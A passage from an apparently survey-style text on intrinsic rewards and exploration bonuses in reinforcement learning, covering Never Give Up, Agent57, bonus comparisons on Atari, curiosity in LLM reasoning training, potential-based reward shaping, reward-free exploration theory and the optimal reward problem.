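Against this baseline, the method doubles performance in three of the six hard exploration games, whereas the paper's abstract claims that it doubles the base agent's performance in all of them. The agent with no bonus did better in two of the other three. The gains in the first three are very large, though. No earlier agent had scored above zero in *Pitfall!* without human demonstrations or hand-crafted features, and this one crossed 14 rooms there before it received its first reward.

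An exploration bonus can lower scores in games with frequent rewards. In *Pong*, where a perfect score is 21, the base agent scored 20.9, while a version of Never Give Up with a single policy and a permanent bonus scored −9.4, which means it lost most of the points. The full agent, which has 32 policies including one with no bonus, scored 19.6. But it scored well below the base agent in *Breakout* (533 compared with 838) and *Beam Rider* (68,700 compared with 111,100). Across all 57 games, its median score was 1,354 per cent of the human benchmark, slightly below the base agent's 1,452 per cent.

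A median doesn't reflect an agent's results in the games it fails at, which Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) set out to improve in *Agent57*. Agent57 was the first reinforcement-learning agent to beat the human benchmark in all 57 games. The best earlier systems had beaten it in 51 or 52. Agent57 keeps the 32 policies but uses separate networks to estimate future task reward and future bonus. It also has a controller that chooses which policy to run in each episode and learns only from the game score. If curiosity doesn't raise the score in a particular game, the controller moves to policies with less of it.

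The bonus doesn't account for all of this result. The controller also chooses how much weight each policy gives to distant rewards, and training the base agent on longer stretches of play was enough to improve its score in *Solaris*. Agent57 also needed a lot of experience. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) lists its score in *Alien* as 3,094 after a billion frames and 252,890 after 90 billion. That paper's own agent, MEME, scored 41,049 after 200 million frames.

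### Do the gains carry over to other games?

Published scores for exploration bonuses are hard to compare because each new bonus tends to come with a better learning algorithm or more training. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) kept both fixed. They trained one strong agent, Rainbow, with each of four bonuses separately, for 200 million frames on each of 60 games. They compared the results with Rainbow using ε-greedy alone, and with NoisyNets, which explores without a bonus by adding random noise to the network's weights.

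The table gives some of the scores. (The fourth bonus, a pseudo-count from a neural image model, scored 4,652 in *Montezuma's Revenge*.)

| Game | ε-greedy | Pseudo-counts | Random Network Distillation | Intrinsic Curiosity Module | NoisyNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 780 | 5,028 | 5,199 | 2,796 | 2,435 |
| *Gravitar* | 1,999 | 1,442 | 1,246 | 1,333 | 1,338 |
| *Venture* | 1,592 | 1,356 | 1,555 | 1,556 | 1,646 |
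| *Seaquest* | 16,045 | 27,028 | 11,821 | 15,470 | 20,898 |
| *Space Invaders* | 4,172 | 2,229 | 3,232 | 4,936 | 9,719 |

In *Montezuma's Revenge* the best bonuses multiplied the score by more than six. In the other hard exploration games, Taïga and colleagues found no visible difference between the bonuses and ε-greedy, except in *Gravitar*, where ε-greedy scored clearly higher. Over the whole suite, each bonus raised the score in a few games and lowered it by about as much in others. Only NoisyNets improved scores generally.

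Taïga and colleagues tested two obvious explanations. Researchers usually tune the size of a bonus on *Montezuma's Revenge*, which might make it too large for easier games, so the team retuned two of the bonuses on five easy games. Scores rose on those five but not on other easy games. The team also extended training to a billion frames, and the bonuses still did not help in the hard games, except for Random Network Distillation in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

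Their explanation is that Rainbow may already provide much of the benefit of a bonus. It stores its experience and replays the surprising parts more often, so it can learn from a rare event without having to reach it many times. Several of the games were labeled "hard" because an older, weaker agent failed at them. This suggests that, beyond Atari as well, a bonus helps less as the underlying learner gets better.

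Never Give Up's results fit this pattern better than they first appear to. Its base agent was much stronger than Taïga and colleagues' and trained on 175 times as many frames, but Random Network Distillation still helped enormously in *Montezuma's Revenge* and lowered the scores in *Private Eye* and *Solaris*. Taïga and colleagues did not test a bonus renewed in every episode together with a policy that ignores it. That combination produced gains in *Pitfall!* and *Private Eye* that the older bonuses had not.

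More recent work gives little reason to expect one bonus to suit every task. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites earlier findings that episodic bonuses matter more than lifelong ones in worlds that a program generates afresh, such as MiniGrid's small mazes. That makes sense, since a lifelong count of places visited helps little when the places keep changing.

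In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) judge a policy by how well the experience it collects can substitute for the experience that other policies would have collected. They construct one simple environment in which, for each of four kinds of objective (count-based, prediction-error, empowerment and information-gain), a policy that maximises the objective gathers less useful experience by this standard than some other available policy. They also prove that existing intrinsic rewards lead to the best exploration under certain conditions, so the environment is a counterexample, not evidence of how often the failure occurs in practice.

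### Bonuses in the training of reasoning models

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes out a solution and earns a reward if the final answer is right. As with the lock, a long chain of steps leads to a single reward at the end, but a language model doesn't start by choosing steps at random. If its earlier training gives it a 0.9 probability of getting each of ten steps right, it will solve the problem in about 35 per cent of attempts. Even at 0.6 per step, it will succeed about once in 165 attempts.

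The difficulty often comes later, as training makes rewarded answers more likely. The model's attempts become more alike, and it may stop trying approaches that would have solved the remaining problems. Researchers measure this with *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Suppose one model solves every problem with probability 0.3 per attempt, while another always solves 40 per cent of the problems and never solves the rest. The second model scores higher at pass@1, with 40 per cent against 30, but at pass@8 it still scores 40 per cent while the first scores about 94.

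*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) addresses this loss of diversity with a classical method, the upper confidence bound, which gives extra credit to options the learner has seldom tried. The options here are final answers, which repeat often enough to count. Two whole solutions hardly ever use exactly the same words, so each one would count as new. With this bonus, and with careful handling of its positive and negative signals, pass@k on test problems improved for all $k$. The paper also proposes a version that rewards variety within a single batch of attempts instead of novelty over the whole of training, and reports that this version balances accuracy and diversity better.

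The method behind these gains works only when a program can verify the answers and the number of possible answers is manageable, which excludes most writing and open-ended research. The experiments covered only problems that the model answers in a single turn. The paper suggests that exploration may matter more over many turns, which is plausible because an agent that acts repeatedly is more like the player in *Montezuma's Revenge*. *CDE* (2025) also uses curiosity-driven exploration to train language models, aiming to make the training more efficient.

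### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

In all these systems, designers add a reward to make an agent better at a task that the reward does not describe. The agent may instead become good at earning the added reward. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows when an added reward is certain not to cause this problem.

Their method starts by giving each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. The potential can be anything the designer likes, such as a guess at how close the state is to the goal. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives an extra reward of

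$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

An agent therefore gains by moving to a state with a higher potential and pays when it leaves. Over a whole path from $s_0$ to $s_T$, the payments in between cancel out:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the path ends in a state with zero potential, or goes on forever with $\gamma$ below 1 and bounded potentials, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. That amount is the same whatever the agent does, so it can't change which policy is best.

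With a reward of 2 for the key, the corridor robot went right even when it knew the cupboard was empty. Suppose instead that the key's square has a potential of 2 and every other square has 0, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Stepping onto the key's square earns $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$. Stepping off it loses 2, or 1.8 after discounting, so the two cancel. If the cupboard is empty, going right now has a return of 0 and the robot takes the coin. If the prize is there, going right is still worth 4.5. The robot still gets a reward for reaching the key before it has ever seen the prize.

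A badly chosen reward can do more damage than sending the robot to an empty cupboard. If the robot earned 2 every time it stepped onto the key's square, it could step off and on again forever. Its return would be $2/(1-0.81)$, or about 10.5, while fetching the key and going on to the prize would be worth only 6.5, so it would never open the cupboard. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures to added rewards that were not potential-based. They also proved that any other form of added reward may make a worse policy look best, unless one knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their result by describing the full set of changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies.

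Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* gives another way to see why potential-based rewards don't change the goal. Many learning algorithms estimate the return from each action in each state, starting from an initial guess. Wiewiora proved that an agent with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as an agent without them whose initial guesses include the potentials. The added reward therefore works like a hint about where to look, which the agent corrects from experience.

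Ordinary exploration bonuses don't have this form, because the agent loses no reward when it leaves a novel state. While such a bonus lasts, the best policy for the combined reward may not be the best one for the task. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a persistent bonus can bias the trained policy in this way, and recommends bonuses that fade to zero once the agent understands its surroundings. Burda and colleagues saw a similar effect in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Once their agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often started taking risks, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull or slipping between laser gates. These situations were probably still fairly new to the agent because it had often died in them.

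Empowerment does not fade, but a designer could use it as a potential. With $\gamma$ close to 1, the grid robot would gain about 0.42 for stepping out of a corner, where its empowerment is 2.58 bits, to the next cell along the wall, where it is 3.00. It would lose the same amount by going back. The bonus would still give the robot some help in reaching places with more options, but no lasting reason to stay there if its task lay elsewhere. However, the theorem guarantees only that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, not that the robot will find that policy or find it any sooner.

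A bonus can make an agent more capable without becoming part of its final goal, at least insofar as the reward defines that goal. A designer can let the bonus fade, build it from potentials, or train a separate policy that ignores it. Never Give Up trained such a task-only policy, which in *Pitfall!* scored thousands of points that the base agent never found. The separation was incomplete. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suspect that what the shared network learned from the bonus interfered slightly with the task-only policy in *Breakout* and *Beam Rider*. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the policy with the largest bonus outscored the task-only policy, because the latter struggled to learn from rewards that came long after the actions that earned them.

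## What agents learn when intrinsic reward is all they get

When an agent receives both an intrinsic reward and a task reward, it is hard to tell which of them produced its skills. Some researchers have therefore removed the task reward to see what the agent learns without it.

These experiments bear on two claims. The first is that training on an intrinsic reward builds abilities an agent can later use for other goals. The second is that an agent that keeps pursuing the intrinsic reward outperforms one that doesn't. A child who loves taking clocks apart may become a good engineer and lose interest in clocks, which would fit the first claim but not the second. An agent's current goal contributes to its capability only if the second claim is true.

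### Playing without a score

In 2018, Burda and colleagues ran the first large test of pure curiosity, in the same study as the maze with the noisy television. They used 54 simulated environments: 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, a two-player version of *Pong*, two mazes, a juggling task and a walking robot with eight joints. The agents' only reward was their error in predicting features of the next image. The researchers recorded the game scores but never gave them to the agents.

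In most games the curious agents' scores rose during training. They outscored random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games when their features were learned by predicting the agent's own actions, and in 70 per cent when the features came from a fixed random network. Random play is a weak baseline, but in some games the curious agents scored about as well as agents trained on the score itself. In others, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, the curious agents did worse than random play.

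Curiosity can raise an agent's score in *Breakout* even when the agent isn't rewarded for points. The player scores by bouncing a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. As the wall breaks up, the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated and harder to predict, so the agent earns more curiosity reward by hitting more bricks.

In *Pong*, the curious agent's games grew longer while its score levelled off, because it was keeping the ball in play instead of trying to win. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies eventually lasted so long that the game emulator malfunctioned. These agents had learned to return the ball reliably, a skill that an agent with the goal of winning could have used. That supports the first claim, but their continuing curiosity kept them from winning.

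Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity matches the score so often because people design games to lead players through new challenges. If so, the match reflects game design as much as curiosity. It would probably be weaker in a warehouse, where good work is mostly repetitive.

The agents did best in *Super Mario Bros.*, where progress means moving on to new scenery. With 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel instead of 128, the agents discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. Burda and colleagues expect purely curious agents to improve as the underlying learning algorithms do. This is compatible with Taïga and colleagues' finding that bonuses help strong learners less, because the agents in that study also had a task reward, and a better learner can learn more from that reward without a bonus.

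Some of what the *Mario* agents learned also carried over to new levels. Agents that had practised on the first level explored the second much better than agents starting from scratch. On the third level, which has a night-time colour scheme, only the agents with action-based features benefited from their practice. The reward on the new levels was still curiosity, so this experiment doesn't show whether the skills would have helped with another goal.

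### Why the agents learned not to die

Most of these agents learned to avoid dying, although their reward included no explicit term for death. The training set-up might explain this. Learning algorithms usually receive a signal when an episode ends, and they count no reward after it. An agent that gets a positive reward at each step can therefore earn more by postponing the end. Burda and colleagues point out that a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough for a high score in *Breakout*, and that an agent with negative rewards will try to end the game as fast as it can.

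They therefore removed the end-of-game signal. When an agent lost its last life, the algorithm kept adding up reward from the restarted game. Death was then just another transition, "to be avoided only if it is boring".

Dying was usually boring, because it sent the agent back to the opening, which the agent had seen many times and could predict well. Suppose the agent earns a bonus of 1 per step in unfamiliar parts of the game and 0.1 per step in the opening, and needs 50 steps to get back to where it died. Ignoring discounting, dying reduces its total bonus by $50 \times 0.9 = 45$. If each new game started somewhere unfamiliar, where the agent also earned 1 per step, dying would not reduce its bonus.

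Survival was thus an instrumental goal for these agents, and it depended on where the games restarted. Curiosity gave them a reason to stay alive only because dying sent them back to a place that offered little curiosity reward. An agent rewarded for empowerment has a reason to stay alive wherever death removes its options.

### Correlations in recorded play

Training a new agent for every intrinsic reward is slow, so Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, recorded a fixed set of agents and calculated afterwards how well each scored on several intrinsic objectives. They recorded the agents in *Breakout*, *Seaquest*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and a wood-cutting task in *Minecraft*. The seven agents were one that did nothing, one that acted at random, one trained on the task reward, and two kinds of curious agent, each trained with and without the task reward. *Minecraft*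 had only five of these, making 26 pairs of agent and game, with over two billion time steps in all.

To make the calculations manageable, they shrank each image to 8 by 8 pixels with four levels of brightness. They computed three quantities over each agent's entire training. Input entropy measures how varied the images were. Information gain measures how much the agent's experience revealed about which image follows which action. Their version of empowerment is the mutual information between each action and the next image, given how the agent actually behaved. They also measured each agent's similarity to human players as the number of distinct images that both the agent and the humans saw, divided by the number that either saw.

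The table gives the correlations. A value of 1 means two quantities rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

| | Input entropy | Information gain | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward, *Breakout* | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| Task reward, *Seaquest* | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Task reward, *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Task reward, *Minecraft* | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
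| Task reward, all games | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Human similarity, all games | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

Matusch and colleagues conclude that intrinsic objectives capture human-like play better than task rewards do, since task reward correlates with human similarity at only 0.67. But they measure similarity by which screens players saw, not by how well they played, and an agent that visits more of a game will tend to see more of what humans saw. Even for the most human-like agents, the overlap with the screens humans saw was only 3.5 per cent, partly because the human recordings were much shorter.

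The correlations with task reward are weaker evidence than they look. The results for single games rest on five or seven agents each, and Matusch and colleagues say they are not statistically significant. They also depend heavily on the agent that did nothing, which scored lowest on everything. Without that agent, the correlation between input entropy and task reward, calculated from the published values, falls from 0.28 to −0.13 in *Seaquest* and from 0.19 to −0.12 in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but stays at 0.85 in *Breakout*. So in two of the three Atari games, the apparent link arises mostly because an agent has to do something to score.

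The choice of formula also affects the results. The information-gain figures count each kind of transition once, on the grounds that these games are nearly deterministic and seeing a transition again teaches the agent little. That choice is reasonable, but it changes the correlation between information gain and task reward across all games from −0.44 with full counts to 0.49. In *Breakout*, the agent that acted at random had the most empowerment, since almost any action moves the paddle.

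A correlation also can't show that pursuing an intrinsic objective causes good play. The agents' scores are more direct evidence. This table gives their average task reward per time step over all of training.

| Agent | *Breakout* | *Seaquest* | *Montezuma's Revenge* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.007 | 0.155 | 0.0003 |
| Intrinsic Curiosity Module only | 0.070 | 0.179 | 0 |
| Random Network Distillation only | 0.079 | 0.142 | 0.216 |
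| Task reward only | 0.058 | 0.764 | 0.0003 |
| Intrinsic Curiosity Module and task reward | 0.130 | 1.738 | 1.062 |
| Random Network Distillation and task reward | 0.074 | 1.099 | 4.237 |

In *Breakout*, both agents trained only on novelty outscored the one trained only on the task reward. In *Seaquest*, they did about as well as random play. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent trained only with Random Network Distillation scored hundreds of times higher than the task-only agent, but only about a twentieth as high as the agent trained with both. In each game, an agent with both rewards scored highest. Matusch and colleagues took the task-only agent from a different software library than the agents with novelty rewards, so some of its disadvantage may come from the code.

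### Exploring first and learning the task afterwards

Researchers test whether intrinsic training builds reusable ability by letting an agent explore without a task, then giving it one and measuring how fast it learns. Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) standardized this test in the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (*URLB*). It has three simulated bodies (a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm) with four tasks each, such as walking, flipping or reaching for a corner.

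Laskin and colleagues compared eight intrinsic rewards, including several kinds of curiosity and skill discovery, using the same learning algorithm for each. An agent first trains for up to two million steps with only the intrinsic reward, then for 100,000 steps with only the task reward, starting from the networks it has already trained. A score of 100 per cent means the agent does as well as the same algorithm does after two million steps on the task.

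The best methods reached 40 to 70 per cent. When the agents received exact positions and speeds instead of images, an agent with no pretraining was competitive with most pretrained ones. Pretraining helped more with images, which suggests that much of its benefit came from learning to interpret them. Skill-discovery methods, which are the closest to empowerment, did worse on average than the other kinds of method.

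More exploration didn't reliably help either. In 9 of 18 comparisons, scores after fine-tuning stayed flat or fell as pretraining went on. Laskin and colleagues call this potentially the biggest drawback of the methods they tested, though they suspect it was partly due to how the agents switched to the new task. Behavior learned over two million steps of seeking novelty may also interfere with learning that task.

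These scores are now mostly of historical interest. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reports near-optimal results from images with an agent that learns a model of its world during pretraining. The paper also notes that the benchmark's world hardly changes between the two phases, which is a weakness. An agent that has modelled how the walker's legs move needs to learn little more than which movements now earn a reward. Pretraining still helped when the researchers altered the visuals and disturbed the environment, but the paper warns that real-world use would need further precautions.

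Sekar and colleagues had already shown the advantage of learning a world model with Plan2Explore, which explores where its five small networks disagree. They tested it on 20 control tasks, with only images as input. After exploration, they supplied a formula for the task reward, which the system used to label its stored experience. It then trained a new policy inside the world model, without taking another step in the environment. Plan2Explore was competitive with Dreamer, an agent that uses the same kind of world model but received the task reward throughout, and beat it at making a one-legged robot hop.

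In a second test, Plan2Explore had 1,000 episodes to explore and then 100 to 150 episodes with the task reward. It eventually matched Dreamer on all the tasks.

Sekar and colleagues' most telling experiment used a simulated cheetah. They tested whether the world model Dreamer built while learning to run forward was good enough to train policies for running backward, flipping forward and flipping backward. Dreamer's model did about as badly on these tasks as a model built from random movements. Plan2Explore's model worked well for all four tasks and beat Dreamer's on the three new ones.

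This is good evidence for the first claim. An agent rewarded only for running forward gains nothing by finding out what happens when it lands on its back, so its model of those states is poor. But the policies that ran and flipped had no curiosity reward, and only the data and the model carried over from the first phase. Dreamer's failure also doesn't show that a task-driven agent can't acquire such a model, because nothing in its training indicated that other tasks would follow.

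Potential empowerment has not yet had an equally demanding test, since Ji and colleagues know of no earlier method that maximises it at scale in complex continuous worlds.

### How much exploration prepares an agent for any goal

Theorists have worked out how much an agent must explore a small environment to be able to plan for any reward function. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), by Jin and colleagues, splits the problem into two phases. The agent first explores for $K$ episodes without any reward. It then receives a reward function, possibly one an opponent designed to expose gaps in its knowledge, and must plan a nearly optimal policy using only the data it recorded. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) calls the number of exploration episodes needed the *sample complexity*.

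To succeed, the agent must try every action often enough in every state it has a realistic chance of reaching, because the later reward could be in any of them. Jin and colleagues' algorithm does this without a curiosity reward. It takes one state at a time, assigns a reward to that state alone, and uses a standard learning algorithm to visit it as often as possible.

Later algorithms need less data. The one in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) reduces the agent's uncertainty about how well any policy would do under any reward. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the requirement for a still better one, by Ménard and colleagues. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, it is

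$$K \approx \frac{SAH}{\varepsilon^2}\left(S + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

Here $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $H$ the number of steps in an episode, $\varepsilon$ how far the final policy may fall short of the best one, and $\delta$ the permitted chance of failure. Halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the number of episodes needed, and so does doubling $S$ when $S$ is large. A 20-by-20 grid has four times as many states as a 10-by-10 grid, so it takes about 16 times as many episodes of the same length.

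Ménard and colleagues' agent earns a bonus of $1/n$ for an action it has taken $n$ times in a state, instead of the usual $1/\sqrt{n}$. Such a fast-falling bonus is safe here, probably because the agent has no task reward that could lead it to stop exploring early.

Preparing for every possible goal is expensive, and knowing something about the goal makes it cheaper. If the later reward will come from a list of $N$ candidates, the same paper reports a requirement of about

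$$\frac{H^3SA\,\log N\,\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

The number of episodes needed grows in proportion to the number of states instead of its square, although it rises faster with the length of an episode. Preparing for a million candidate goals takes only twice as many episodes as preparing for a thousand.

An agent that sees images has too many possible states to satisfy either formula, so it has to generalise from one state to similar ones. "Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration" cites a result for worlds that $d$ features can describe in a suitably simple way. In those worlds, the requirement grows with $d^3H^6$ and does not depend on the number of states.

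These theorems establish the first claim under their assumptions, since a single round of exploration can serve any later goal. They don't support the second, because in the planning phase the agent maximises only the reward it has been given, and any further interest in exploring would distract it.

### What skill discovery leaves out

Skill-discovery methods give an agent a set of ready-made policies instead of a record of its world. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) proves that methods that maximise the mutual information between skills and states generally do not give the agent a suitable skill for every task, however many skills it learns.

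They describe each policy by the share of time it spends in each state, with later steps counting for less. Suppose a robot can be in three places, A, B and C, and has three basic policies to choose from:

| Policy | Time in A | Time in B | Time in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Second | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Third | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Maximising mutual information favours policies that are as far as possible from the average of the policies chosen. If the robot uses the first two equally often, their average is 47.5 per cent in A, 47.5 in B and 5 in C. Each of the two diverges from that average by about 0.67 bits, but the third policy diverges by only 0.20. Adding the third policy would lower the mutual information, so an ideal learner never uses it, however many skill labels it has. If a reward then appears in C, the best learned skill spends only 5 per cent of its time there,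 compared with 20 per cent for the missing policy.

In general, every skill that these methods learn is the best policy for some reward. But apart from special cases, they learn at most as many different skills as there are states, and any extra skill labels only produce duplicates. The number of policies that could be best for some reward can be as high as $A^S$, for $A$ actions and $S$ states. In a 25-cell grid with five actions, that means at most 25 different skills, out of up to about $3 \times 10^{17}$ policies.

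Eysenbach and colleagues also prove a more favourable result for an agent that starts from the average of all its skills and then adapts. They score adaptation by adding the reward the agent still misses afterwards to the divergence between its new distribution over states and its original one, so lower is better. By this measure, the average of the skills is the best possible starting point for the worst-case reward. In the example, no basic policy is more than 0.67 bits from the average, while a robot that started with the first policy and needed the second would be about 3.5 bits away.

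The proof assumes a learner that can directly adjust how much time it spends in each state, without first gathering data on how its actions affect this. Eysenbach and colleagues describe this as a very strong, hypothetical algorithm. Real agents adjust the weights of a network instead, and they may learn more easily from another starting point.

The guarantee from Ji and colleagues (2026) applies to a more limited agent, which can only pick the best of its existing skills. In their small simulated worlds, the guaranteed return was closer to the actual return when the agent had firmer control over where it ended up, and further below it when the agent had more skills. The guarantee is therefore most useful for an agent with strong control over a few clearly different outcomes. Once the reward arrives, even that agent stops pursuing empowerment and instead picks whichever skill earns the most.

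## Why selection can favour curious agents: reward search and evolution

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose an intrinsic reward by hand and then measured its effect on the agent. One can also ask which reward an agent should have if it will be judged only by its results. If a reward for exploring often produces the best results, then any process that selects agents by results, including natural selection, will tend to produce curious ones.

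### The optimal reward problem

Reinforcement learning usually treats the designer's goal and the agent's reward as the same thing. Singh, Lewis and Barto, in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated them, and Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, developed the idea further. *Fitness* is the score by which a designer judges an agent's whole life; in nature it is reproductive success. The *internal reward* is the signal the agent learns from. The optimal reward problem is to find the internal reward that leads to the highest expected fitness:

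$$r^*_A = \arg\max_{r \in R_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{E\sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\langle A(r),E\rangle}\big[F(h)\big]$$

Here $A$ is an agent with a particular learning algorithm, memory and lifespan, and $R_A$ is the set of rewards it could have. An agent with reward $r$ in an environment $E$, drawn from a distribution $P$, produces a life history $h$ with fitness $F(h)$. The agent learns how to get reward during its life, while an outer search, by a designer or by evolution, compares whole lives and keeps the reward that led to the highest fitness.

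Fitness is one of the candidate rewards, so by definition the best reward can't do worse than fitness. We need experiments to find out how much better another reward can do and whether that reward resembles curiosity.

In one of Singh and colleagues' experiments, a simulated bird lives for 10,000 steps on a three-by-three grid. Each row is a dead-end corridor, and one corridor has a worm at its end. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can see a worm only when it is on the same square, and its fitness is the number of worms it eats.

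The bird learns a model of its world and plans with it, but the model doesn't keep track of where the bird has already looked. Its reward is

$$r = \beta_F\,\phi_F + \beta_c\left(1-\frac{1}{c}\right)$$

where $\phi_F$ is 1 when the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same situation. The second term is 0 for an action the bird took one step ago, 0.9 for one it took ten steps ago and 0.99 after a hundred steps. A count bonus fades for good, but this one recovers if the bird stays away for long enough.

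Singh and colleagues searched over the two weights. The table gives averages over 200 sampled environments.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on recency | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the bird acts at random) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Fitness only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random. Its model predicted more food where it had found food before, so it got stuck there, but each new worm appeared in another corridor. The bird with the best reward went through the corridors systematically. It still needed the small reward for eating, because otherwise it would have eaten only by accident.

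This supports the second claim about intrinsic training, that an agent can do better by continuing to pursue an intrinsic reward. The bird should never stop exploring. A potential-based reward could not have helped in the same way, because it leaves the best policy unchanged, and the bird gets stuck by following the policy it works out from the reward for eating.

Another experiment by Singh and colleagues led to something like play. An agent on a six-by-six grid can open two boxes, but they contain no food for the first 10,000 steps of its 20,000-step life. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one gives the agent −0.05 for most of the steps it spends hungry, but only −0.01 when it has just opened a box. The agent therefore spends the first half of its life opening boxes, and when food arrives it has already learned where they are and how to open them. Some other reward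 functions made the agent open boxes even more, but then it didn't take the time to eat.

The reward for opening boxes resembles the reward for keys in the corridor, because each depends on a fact about one kind of world. The recency term doesn't refer to worms or corridors, so it is closer to the intrinsic rewards of earlier sections. Singh and colleagues argue that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ in degree, depending on how directly the rewarded behaviour leads to fitness.

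### The benefit depends on the agent's limits

The box-opening agent would not have needed a special reward if it had lived long enough to learn from food alone. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, turned this into a general claim about bounded agents, meaning agents with limited time, memory, data or planning ability. In simplified notation, let $J(r,\theta)$ be the expected fitness of an agent with internal reward $r$ and abilities $\theta$, such as how far ahead it can plan. If the designer can only build agents with abilities in some set $\Theta$, the gain from using a reward other than fitness, $r_F$, is

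$$\Delta(\Theta) = \max_{r,\;\theta\in\Theta} J(r,\theta)\;-\;\max_{\theta\in\Theta} J(r_F,\theta)$$

Sorg and colleagues claim that this gain is above zero for many kinds of bounded agent, and conjecture that it disappears for an unbounded one. They don't prove the conjecture, but it seems to follow from their definitions. Their unbounded set contains every possible rule for turning an agent's history into actions, including the best one, so no change of reward can improve on it.

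To test the effect of planning depth, they kept the same bird and corridors, let the bird see the worm from anywhere, and varied how many steps ahead it could plan from 0 to 9. At depth 0, the bird acts at random whatever its reward is. From depth 8 upwards, it can plan a route to the worm from any square, so rewarding it only for eating was optimal. At the depths in between, adding the recency term helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

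Sorg and colleagues expect this pattern to hold for other limits too. The benefit is greatest for agents of middling ability, because very weak agents can't make use of a better reward and very strong ones don't need it. One grid with nine squares can't establish that the pattern is general. It also can't show where a modern system would fall on the curve, since a system may plan well in some domains and badly in others.

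Curiosity may also be a second-best remedy for missing memory. When Sorg and colleagues hid the worm again and measured long-run performance, the bird with the best reward ate 0.0745 worms per step. An agent that remembered which corridors it had checked since its last meal ate 0.1153, about 55 per cent more. The recency term in the bird's reward therefore made up for only part of the missing memory.

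In a different environment, the best reward made the agent avoid what it couldn't predict. The middle of the grid was a dark room in which the agent couldn't tell two squares apart. With a reward only for eating, the agent kept entering the room and leaving on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side, and it ate only 0.0138 worms per step. The best reward had a weight of 0.267 on eating, 0.047 on actions the agent had seldom tried, and −0.963 on errors in the agent's model. An agent with this reward took the longer route around the room and ate 0.0895 worms per step, close to the 0.0903 of the best agent that avoided the room.

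That is nearly the opposite of the reward for prediction error that Burda and colleagues gave their game-playing agents. The small novelty term was still useful, because an agent that only avoided errors would never have built a model. Almost the same weights also worked well in a world where a fan blew the agent away from the worm.

In Sorg and colleagues' last experiment, an agent had to swing a two-jointed arm above a line, and the most useful extra reward was the height of the arm's tip, which has nothing to do with curiosity. The experiments therefore give good evidence that a bounded agent can benefit from a reward that differs from fitness, but weaker evidence that this reward will favour curiosity. Whether it does depends on the agent's limitations and its environment.

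### Searching over thousands of rewards

In the bird experiments, the researchers chose the components of the reward, and the search only set their weights. A wider search would better test whether curiosity emerges by itself. Ackley and Littman (1991) combined evolution with learning in an early artificial-life simulation, and describe one population's "success and ultimate demise". Singh and colleagues list this simulation among earlier evolutionary searches for reward functions, which had not directly addressed intrinsic motivation. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) later presented a way to improve a reward gradually during an agent's life.

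In *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020) searched over short computer programs that calculate a reward. Each program could combine up to seven operations, such as training a neural network or comparing two lists of numbers. This gave about 52,000 distinct programs, including some that researchers had already published. The team ran about half of them, starting with those they estimated were most promising.

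The winning program, FAST, has only five operations. It trains a network to guess the agent's action from the state the action led to. It applies this network to the states before and after each step, and gives a high reward when the two guesses are very different. Thirteen of the 16 best programs were versions of this idea, which Alet and colleagues believe was new.

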